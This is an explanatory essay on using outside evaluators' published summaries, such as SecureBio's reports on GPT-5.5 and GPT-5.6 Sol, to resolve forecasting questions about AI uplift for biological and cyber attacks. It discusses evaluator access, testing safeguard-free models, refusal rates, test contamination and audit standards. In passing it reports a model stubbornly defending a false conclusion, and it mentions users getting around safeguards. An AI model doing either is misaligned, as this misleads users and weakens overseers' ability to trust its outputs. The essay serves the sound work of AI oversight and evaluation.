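# Using outside evaluators' summary judgements to resolve forecasting questions about AI uplift

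## What an evaluator's attestation is and how a forecasting question uses one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for how much they could help someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Outside organisations do part of this testing. Most of the evidence stays private, some because it is a trade secret and some because it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm. For example, a question set that measures whether a model can troubleshoot work on a dangerous virus is also, in part, a study guide for that work. The public sees a page or so, sometimes one sentence, that includes the outside tester's judgement.

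Members of forecasting platforms estimate the probability of future events, such as whether an AI model will give attackers substantial help by a certain date. Someone must eventually resolve that question as YES or NO. The developer and the evaluator have the data that would answer it, but the person resolving the question has only the evaluator's summary, which may be a page or a single sentence.

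### Uplift and capability thresholds

Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to carry out an attack with an AI model, compared with a stated baseline such as internet search alone. A claim of uplift needs to specify the person, the task and the baseline. In an invented example, 4 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task using internet search, and 8 of another 40 complete it when they also have a model. The model doubles the success rate, but 80% of the novices who have it still fail. Deciding whether that uplift is "substantial" requires a written definition of the term. The same model might not help trained virologists with this task but might help them considerably with a harder one.

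The choice of actor changes evaluators' actual verdicts too. When SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it judged that their refusal to give practical detail probably limited uplift for novices, but that experienced actors might still gain. A question about whether GPT-5.5 "provides uplift" could resolve either way on that judgement if it didn't specify the type of actor.

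Developers define capability thresholds in their own safety policies. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two for biology and chemistry, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model is High if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. The Critical threshold for cyber concerns what the model can do without human intervention, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. A model can therefore reach this threshold without anyone having compared attackers with and without the model.

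A developer may also make a precautionary designation, treating a model as having reached a threshold without having shown that it has. OpenAI made one for Astra, at the High level in biology and chemistry, after the model passed the indicative mark on three of four tests. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests no longer distinguish between strong models, and said that laboratory uplift studies might still change the conclusion. So a question worded "OpenAI treats the model as High" resolves YES on Astra, but one worded "the model gives novices uplift" remains open.

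### What makes a judgement an attestation

These designations appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that publishing test results there provides evidence for safety claims and lets third parties examine the method. Third parties largely lose that ability when the card contains only an attestation, which is a published summary judgement by an external evaluator, based on data that stay private. An external evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about it.

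An evaluator's attestation currently provides less assurance than an accountant's signature on a company's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for something closer to the accountant's role. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, the outside party relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties rather than about how the company as a whole handles risk.

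### The evaluators, and the firms that only supply tests

Six organisations matter most here:

- SecureBio studies catastrophic biological risks and tests models on virology, laboratory troubleshooting and protein design.
- METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and it reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or covertly pursue goals that nobody gave them.
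- Irregular is a security company that measures how well models find software flaws and carry out attacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models for several kinds of severe risk, including biological and cyber misuse.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Department of Commerce, and OpenAI lists it beside SecureBio among the outside evaluators of GPT-5.5's biological capabilities.

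A question about biological weapons can rarely use a verdict from METR or Apollo, however well regarded, because their main work lies elsewhere.

System cards also name outside firms that did not judge the model. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, worked with OpenAI to write 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, developed a test in which the model predicts how well altered viral shells will package. Velocity Bio supplied unpublished laboratory measurements of a human protein. OpenAI ran all three tests on Astra, set the scores that would count as worrying (with some advice from outside experts) and drew the conclusions. These firms are contractors or suppliers to the developer's own testing, so their names in the card are not evidence that anyone outside OpenAI assessed Astra. Question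 text that accepts "testing with an outside partner" would nevertheless count their contributions.

An independent third party chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. One organisation can both supply a test for the developer to run and act as an independent evaluator, as SecureBio does in the Astra card. OpenAI ran SecureBio's 322 virology questions itself and reports a score of 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio also tested the model and got 57.8% on its virology test, excluding refused questions. If a forecasting question were whether Astra "scores above 60% on SecureBio's virology test", the card's 63.11% figure would support YES and the other two would support NO.

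It is rarer for an evaluator to work without the developer's cooperation. METR's website lists fifteen model evaluations and labels twelve of them "Partnership". The other three, which cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, are labelled "No company involvement". Those developers release their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models without asking permission. Pre-release testing of a closed model happens on the developer's terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public information usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

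### From the test to the reader

The developer first decides what the evaluator will test. It usually provides a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, which may differ from the version it later releases. It may also provide a helpful-only model, which is trained without learned refusals, so that the evaluator can measure what the model can do and not just what it will agree to do. Some evaluators call this version "railfree". For GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a railfree one. SecureBio had several checkpoints of the same model, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the one that "was stated to be" the launch candidate. If that statement were wrong, the attestation would describe a model that was not released, and readers would have no way to notice.

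The evaluator then turns its results into findings and sends them to the developer. The public doesn't see the questions, the transcripts or the attack methods, mostly for good reasons. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends different levels of detail for different readers. Under its advice, developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities, while governments and other trusted bodies can have sensitive material under controls. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model, for instance an account of how the evaluator built and validated a dataset instead of the dataset itself. That is still a fair amount of information, and much more than a one-sentence judgement provides. In particular, a single sentence doesn't show how close the call was, because an evaluator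 that was torn can publish the same sentence as one that had no doubts.

The developer then summarises the findings in its system card and decides what to include. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that SecureBio's assessment covered biological knowledge, agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), refusal behaviour and manual evaluation. The passage on biological capabilities includes benchmark scores, comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a caution from SecureBio's experts that one striking response might not work in practice, but no overall judgement on whether Astra gives a novice or an expert uplift. SecureBio may or may not have reached one. In its own report, it had credited GPT-5.6 Sol with "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications). A forecaster who had predicted a comparable sentence about Astra would not find one in OpenAI's summary.

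Sometimes the evaluator also publishes its own report, which readers can compare with the developer's summary. For Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI's account largely matches Irregular's. The card gives an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, a rise of 32 percentage points, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the same rise, from 27% to 59%. Irregular also notes that most of its Medium and Hard challenges on real software and hardware remained unsolved. OpenAI's summary gives the total, 86 solved out of 226, without that breakdown. The omission is small, but it could determine how a question about "hard" targets resolves.

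Even an evaluator's own report may need the developer's approval. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. Reports can also change after publication. OpenAI released the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and logged six sets of changes by the end of the month, including corrected scores on a health benchmark. None of the logged changes affected the biological or cyber findings, but a question that refers only to "the system card" leaves unclear which version counts.

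### How a forecasting question resolves

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, a question's resolution criteria define what counts as YES and what counts as NO. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and they override anything in the background section that conflicts with them. Each question has a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date, by which the platform expects an answer. Only the platform's administrators can resolve a question, though for a few important questions Metaculus gives the decision to a named person or group, called a Resolution Council.

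A yes-or-no question can also end without a score if Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous or annuls it. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, including when the available material doesn't address the point. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's text didn't provide for them, or when one of the question's assumptions didn't hold. If the evaluator named in an uplift question tests the model but publishes nothing about uplift, the administrators may have to choose Ambiguous. If the evaluator publishes a clear verdict about experts but the question refers only to "attackers", forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether the verdict counts, and annulment becomes likely.

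An evaluator's silence can also bias how a question resolves. Metaculus warns against criteria that set the burden of proof so high that the question tends to resolve NO, and against criteria that provide no way to resolve NO. An evaluator that finds little cause for alarm may have no reason to write "this model gives no uplift". If it says nothing, a question that requires a positive statement for YES will resolve NO whether the evaluator found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never tested the model. If NO requires an explicit denial, the question may never resolve.

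Most questions also name a resolution source, the document or person that determines the outcome. Metaculus distinguishes two reasons for naming one. Sometimes the question is about what the source itself does, such as how many electoral votes the US Electoral College awards. In other cases, forecasters care about the truth and accept the source as a fair approximation, as with a national health agency's count of COVID-19 deaths. Metaculus acknowledges that many questions leave it unclear which reason applies. If a source disappears or proves inadequate, the administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question's text forbids this.

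That remedy works for deaths because other people can count them. An administrator who doubts the agency's total can look at hospital records, local registers or excess mortality. An administrator who suspects that the evaluator overstated the finding, or that the developer's paraphrase softened it, usually has nothing to check the attestation against. Few others, if any, had the same checkpoint with its safeguards off, and the evaluator keeps at least some of its questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Forecasters have the same problem before the attestation is published. They must estimate both whether the model helps attackers and what an organisation will choose, or be allowed, to write about it, and a single probability mixes the two.

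There are three views of what an attestation is worth under these conditions. The first is that a qualified evaluator's summary is good enough to resolve a question, because it is the best-informed judgement anyone outside the developer is likely to provide. The second is that a verdict without its evidence cannot settle whether uplift exists, however competent the evaluator. The third is that the question should be about what an evaluator will publish rather than whether uplift exists, so it resolves on whether the evaluator makes a particular statement.

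## The case for resolving on a qualified evaluator's summary

An outside evaluator's summary is an imperfect basis for resolving an uplift question, but the alternatives have worse defects. The summary comes from people who had access to the model, knew the subject and didn't build the model. The developer's own verdict comes from the company that wants to sell it. A real attack would be stronger evidence, but it would probably come long after the resolution date, and investigators might never establish how much a model had helped. Scores on knowledge tests are available early and anyone can read them, but they measure what a model knows rather than what an attacker could do with it.

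One argument for accepting a qualified evaluator's summary is that nobody should publish the full data from biological tests, so a question that requires the data can never resolve. Another is that specialists who worked with the model know more about it than most readers could learn from the data. Readers still need a way to tell a careful summary from a careless one, and the terms of the evaluator's access help them do this. If the evaluator states which version it tested, for how long, with which safeguards and under whose control, readers can judge how much weight the summary deserves without seeing the data.

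### Reasons to keep the data private

Canada's innovation ministry recommends selective disclosure, which means giving developers, governments and the public different amounts of detail. This helps forecasters, who never see the sensitive material, because a government body that has read it could contradict an evaluator that overstates its findings in public. That protection depends on the government body being willing to object publicly, and the ministry's advice is not binding.

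Keeping the questions secret also keeps the tests usable, partly because it prevents developers from training on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on protecting developers' secrets, although evaluators' privacy and security matter just as much.

SecureBio guards against this by keeping a separate set of holdout questions that it shares with no outside organisation. It regularly compares models' results on these with their results on the shared questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions has probably seen them before. SecureBio also plants canary strings (distinctive text that helps reveal a leak) in its tests and forbids developers to train on any part of the tests.

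For its private tests, SecureBio withholds the solutions and scoring information even from the developer, and it reports only overall statistics so that a company can't pick out particular tasks and optimise for them. This is stricter than the Canadian advice on what developers may see. It also means that a question writer who insisted on seeing the holdout tasks would weaken every later result that relied on them.

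In its account of a discussion among government testing bodies, UK AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question. It says that openness about methods can conflict with preventing others from reproducing a dangerous capability, though this conflict is probably weaker for tests of harmless abilities. The case for secrecy is strongest for biological misuse.

### What specialists can tell from the evidence

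In April 2026 three scientists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. All three had doctorates and, between them, 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. In one exchange the model received a description of some samples and a research aim, and proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a completed but unpublished study. It then correctly interpreted two figures from that study.

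A member of the public who read the transcript would have seen a plausible research plan. Only someone who knew of the unpublished work could recognise that practising scientists had made similar choices, and that the model was unlikely to have copied them from the literature. The model also misread a publication and defended its false conclusion under further questioning until an expert pointed out the error, which a lay reader could easily have missed.

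The model refused so often in two of the experts' virological specialities that even they had difficulty establishing how much it knew. Because SecureBio reports this, readers can discount the judgement on virology accordingly. They would have had no reason to do so if the published summary had included only the judgement that the model's knowledge was "impressively nuanced".

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

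The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations, has tried to specify what evaluators should secure and disclose. It published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the nonprofit research lab that founded and chairs the Forum.

SecureBio helped to develop the standard and has adopted it. Samira Nedungadi, a co-author of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), is a senior research engineer at SecureBio, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's notice for the launch event. The paper's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of CAISI. Evaluators therefore had a large part in writing the standard by which they ask readers to judge them. That calls for some caution, although people who run these tests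 are also well placed to know which restrictions would undermine them.

AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparent methods. An organisation can meet these conditions with one model and fail to meet them with another, depending on what the developer allows. Membership of the Forum is therefore a poor substitute for checking the terms of each evaluation.

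**Access.** The evaluator must at least be able to make open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings as well. It also needs enough computing power for exploratory tests and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests a helpful-only version with the safety filters off. A developer can refuse that request, so SecureBio's promises about publication matter more to a reader. It promises to disclose which configurations it had for each test, and to say in its public report if it believes its access was inadequate.

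**Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio asks some commercial clients to cover the cost of testing and takes no money for other engagements. It promises to disclose funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it lets no AI developer control its research organisationally or financially.

Critics have objected most strongly to these conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. SecureBio's ban on control by any developer would close the second gap for SecureBio itself. His objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that hopes to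 be invited to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, and disclosure doesn't remove that reason.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets firmer limits for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward contingent on their findings. It also recommends that companies embed several evaluating organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. This would help a resolver considerably, because agreement between specialists who worked separately partly substitutes for seeing the data, and a published disagreement would show the resolver that one summary isn't enough.

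**Analytic autonomy.** Under AEF-1, the evaluator controls the scope of the test, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or people's belief in it. But a developer's advice can be useful. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out GPT-5.6 Sol's full abilities, while SecureBio chose the methods. Without such advice, an evaluator might have underestimated the model.

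**Transparent methods.** SecureBio commits to naming the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the scores, the model configurations and the dates of access. If its resources were insufficient, it explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. It has also promised to identify in future reports which tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Readers can use this information to estimate how easily a developer could have trained for a test.

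**Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds information hazards and protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by using its own list of prompts that models should refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and government, or both. Developers have no authority to remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it indicates in a redaction statement whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. That is the most useful thing for someone resolving a question to know about text they can't read. METR has also commented publicly on redactions in a developer's report. In SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report, labels in square brackets replace hazardous details in quotations from the model, so readers can see where some of the cuts were made.

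Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The resolver can then work from the evaluator's wording instead of the developer's summary, which for Astra contained no overall judgement. SecureBio also publishes errata when it finds an error or changes its opinion, which helps the resolver even though a correction could arrive after the question has resolved.

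### The GPT-5.5 report

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Both ran without OpenAI's biological content filters, the separate software that blocks dangerous queries. They still had learned refusals, so neither was a helpful-only model. A reader can use these facts to work out which results to rely on.

The knowledge test scores are fairly reliable because the model refused few or none of the questions. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work, and 56.2% on a similar test of molecular biology, with no refusals on either. It scored 64.7% on a test about especially dangerous human pathogens and refused 0.1% of the questions. On World Class Bio, which has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%. SecureBio reports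 that the model outperformed the human experts on all four tests, except for one expert on World Class Bio who had answered only two questions. Many experts took only part of a test, so the comparison with people is less precise than the decimal places suggest.

The results on multi-step work with tools are less certain. On one set of three tasks, GPT-5.5 matched or exceeded its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but set no record. On another test, a protein-design workflow, it refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the remaining attempts. Some of the refusals also contained partial answers. A reader who knew only that GPT-5.5 was "on par with frontier models" at protein design would put too much weight on that result.

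SecureBio also said that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards and that, with the content filters off, it could not draw a clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse harmful requests. Because of the model's strong reasoning, its blind spots on dual-use topics and these uncertainties, SecureBio's overall judgement was that the potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

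That sentence would support YES on a question about whether an evaluator will raise concerns about expert misuse of GPT-5.5. It would only weakly support YES if the question required a finding that the model does give experts uplift, because SecureBio wrote of potential and said elsewhere that the model "may uplift experienced actors". A resolver who had only OpenAI's list of the model's outside evaluators could not see this difference.

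### The GPT-5.6 Sol report

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. Before the release, SecureBio tested several checkpoints with the content filters off, and this time it also had a helpful-only version. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores below are for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

| Knowledge test | GPT-5.5, later checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol |
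|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | not in the summary post |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four tests in a set run by SecureBio. On the virology, molecular biology and World Class Bio tests, it also scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. In a separate test, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and it recovered 82% of their published performance on average.

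The World Class Bio scores show why a resolver should check which model version each score belongs to. SecureBio's post on GPT-5.6 Sol puts that model about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for GPT-5.5. The April report gives 53.2% for the later pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5, almost 15 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. A different version of GPT-5.5, different software or a different treatment of refusals could explain why the two GPT-5.5 scores differ, and the post doesn't specify which. A question about whether the next model "improves by at least ten points" would resolve no using the first GPT-5.5 score and yes using the second.

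Testing the helpful-only version provided information that testing the launch candidate could not. The helpful-only version set a new high score on a test of DNA order screening, which the launch candidate refused outright. SecureBio judged that the approach the model found would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice.

Describing the manual assessment, SecureBio writes that GPT-5.6 Sol "provided meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although the work still needed human input because the model lacked judgement and perspective. This is close to the explicit statement that question writers hope for, and someone who accepts qualified summaries would use it to resolve a suitably worded question YES.

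The disclosed testing conditions limit which questions the summary sentence can resolve. SecureBio says its scientists did the manual assessment on the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence is therefore good evidence that the model can help experts once its safeguards are removed, but much weaker evidence that experts get the same help from the released product. The post also omits the comparison baseline and a definition of "meaningful", and it is an open question whether tests and conversations of this kind can establish uplift at all.

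After the limited release, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. OpenAI decides whether SecureBio gets early access to its next model, so SecureBio had some reason to leave out the 66% figure. SecureBio published it anyway, which is evidence against Bak-Coleman's worry about future access, though a single case can't show what an evaluator that didn't depend on OpenAI for access would have written.

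SecureBio has followed its own principles well on access but less completely on funding. The GPT-5.5 report and the summary post on GPT-5.6 Sol both describe the model versions and the state of the filters, but neither includes a statement about funding. A resolver who needed one for GPT-5.6 Sol would have to look in SecureBio's longer technical report.

### Who supports outside evaluation, and who counts as qualified

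Several organisations endorse outside evaluation, but they write about testing policy rather than forecasting, and some represent the companies being tested. One of these is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, including OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. It adds the condition "where appropriate" and describes these assessments as a complement to the developer's internal ones. Developers therefore accept that outside evaluators may add expertise, but the report does not endorse treating their judgement as final.

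OpenAI developed the models in both of SecureBio's reports, so it has a direct interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the company heads who have called for embedding outside evaluators. The Forum also has an interest, because its members would do the work. Canada's innovation ministry represents neither OpenAI nor the Forum, and neither does the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Governments have a stake in adoption too, but they don't earn fees from a favourable report. UK AISI, a member of the network, expects shared guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

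The argument also depends on the word "qualified", which has no settled public definition. The EU's AI Office sought experts' advice on one in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the office has since published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A registry would at least let a question refer to a list that the forecasters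 and the resolver can both consult.

Until such a list exists, a question writer could require an evaluation that documents compliance with AEF-1, though this is a demanding test. Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations involving African evaluators with the standard and found that none documented all of its minimum conditions for those participants. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' system cards vary widely in how they describe outside involvement and often omit the methods. They also found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators the access to reassess them. A question with this requirement would therefore accept few attestations, and even those might describe a version of the model that the developer had since changed.

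## The case that a verdict without its evidence cannot settle whether uplift exists

Sceptics of attestations argue that readers can't tell whether a verdict reflects a real finding unless they know how the evaluator tested the model, what access it had and what it left out. An evaluator might publish "we found no significant uplift" after a thorough search that turned up little. It might publish the same words after a week with a model that refused most of its questions, after agreeing to omit a worrying result, or because it wanted to stay on good terms with the developer. Sceptics can hold this view and still accept that SecureBio's scientists judge models honestly and know more virology than their readers do.

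Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not give novices substantial uplift. Suppose also that a careful evaluator with good access would write "no significant uplift" 90% of the time if there is none, and 20% of the time if there is some, because tests miss things. That verdict should raise her probability of no uplift from 50% to about 82%. But if the evaluator was rushed or tactful, the 20% might really be 60%, and the same verdict should raise her probability only to 60%. How far she should move depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and she cannot tell from the verdict alone which case she is in.

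The objection is weaker when the verdict is alarming. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on what the system could do. If a model solves a hard laboratory problem, the evaluator knows that it can, but a failure is less conclusive because better prompting or more time might have produced a success. A sceptic can therefore believe "the model solved our problem" more readily than "the model gives no uplift". But an alarming verdict, such as SecureBio's on GPT-5.6 Sol, still doesn't establish uplift if the reader can't see what the evaluator compared the model with.

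### Early testing by invitation

The early history of outside testing gives the sceptics some support. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. Some people came to think of METR as an auditor, but METR later said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or a research collaboration.

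METR had several reasons for saying that its work was not an audit. It worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the decision to release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. METR received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would need experiments on the final version, with fine-tuning. By METR's account, a forecaster who took its name in that card as evidence of an audit would have been wrong.

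By 2024, critics were complaining that developers hardly used external evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since its work on Claude 2. The critics initially found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with a specialist evaluator before release, when Google DeepMind gave UK AISI what they considered minimal access. They then added a case they had missed, in which Google DeepMind let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn its safety filters down or off. They distinguished specialist evaluation from red-teaming, in which a developer invites several experts to probe a model for perhaps ten hours each, whereas a specialist evaluator may have spent 10,000 hours developing its tests.

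Developers had a partial defence, in that Anthropic said working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff. But a SecureBio employee wrote publicly that the organisation would like to test models for biological risk before release, and that without a government mandate the decision lay with the developers.

That complaint no longer applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. SecureBio has since tested several versions of OpenAI's models before release, and METR now publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's reasons for rejecting the word "audit" still largely apply, because the developer usually chooses the evaluator, the model version and the dates.

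### What current assessments leave out

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes the state of outside assessment at the end of 2025. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out the audits it proposes, so they have an interest in those audits being adopted. However, many of the weaknesses they describe are in their own organisations' work.

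Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, though a few had more. The deepest known access let evaluators query the model, read its written reasoning and some internal documents, test helpful-only versions, interview one staff member, and receive the company's private assurances on particular claims. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal workings. Companies also often declined to guarantee that they wouldn't train on an evaluator's tests.

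Some faults can affect a verdict without the evaluator noticing, because outsiders have limited means of detecting them. An overloaded provider may substitute a weaker version of the model without saying so, a developer may update the model halfway through the tests, and some software bugs appear only after hours of running. Each could lower the model's score, and a reader of the summary would mistake the low score for a lack of ability.

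Verdicts were also hard to compare, because organisations disagreed about what counts as a dangerous capability and often did not write down what would make a model pass or fail. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessors without naming them, so readers could not question them. Brundage and colleagues accept that information hazards justify some of this secrecy but argue that they explain much less than all of it. A biosecurity evaluator has good reason to withhold its test questions, but seldom has a similar reason to withhold its name, the dates of its evaluation or its criteria for passing.

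A correct finding can still mislead if it describes only part of what the developer has built. The paper calls this an abstraction error. A company may run many versions of a model at once, some with fewer restrictions than the public product. It may also add a tool or relax a filter after the test, which changes what an attacker can do even if the model stays the same. If an evaluator correctly found that one version gave novices little help, a forecaster who applied that finding to "the company's models" could still be badly wrong.

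### STREAM, a standard for publishing more

Part of the sceptics' remedy is to publish whatever is safe to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. Four of the eight authors work at METR or SecureBio, and 23 outside experts commented on drafts. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that each test is meant to inform;
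- how its makers built and graded the test;
- which version of the model took it, with which safeguards on, and how the testers tried to draw out its full ability;
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people performed on the same test, or why no such comparison was possible;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

A report scores one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

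In sample text for an imaginary report, the threat is a small group with about $15,000 and no training beyond an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. The developer tests the model's ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. Before running the test, the developer registers with an outside party that a score below 60%, the level that human novices reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of that ability and would call for further tests. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't need.

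If the model scored 55%, a reader can use this to check that the developer set the 60% line in advance, ask whether novices were the right comparison, and see which safeguards were on. If the score was that low because filters blocked a third of the questions, it is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

To meet the criteria on interpretation, a developer would report what evidence would have changed its conclusion, whether anyone notably disagreed, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. A reader could use this information, which a one-sentence verdict lacks, to estimate how close the call was.

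STREAM acknowledges its limits. It grades the reporting and not the tests, so a report could get full marks while describing a badly flawed evaluation, although readers would then have the information they need to spot the flaws. Readers should not treat a high score as a sign that a model is safe. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and offers only preliminary guidance on studies that compare people working with and without a model. A fully compliant report could therefore show in detail how a model performs on benchmarks and still leave open whether it gives anyone uplift.

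The standard also allows attestations. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can omit it without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The statement covers one withheld item, such as how the testers built a sensitive question set, and the reader can still see the scores, the model version and the surrounding reasoning. Sceptics can accept this more easily than an attestation that replaces the whole argument.

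### Auditors who read the confidential evidence

Some evidence will remain too sensitive for any public report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine this material, publish a conclusion with their reasoning, and state whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

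An audit's conclusion would come with an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which shows how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and its dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Length of the audit | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | a few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | already |
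| AAL-2, moderate assurance | several months at least | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | several years | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | continuous | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

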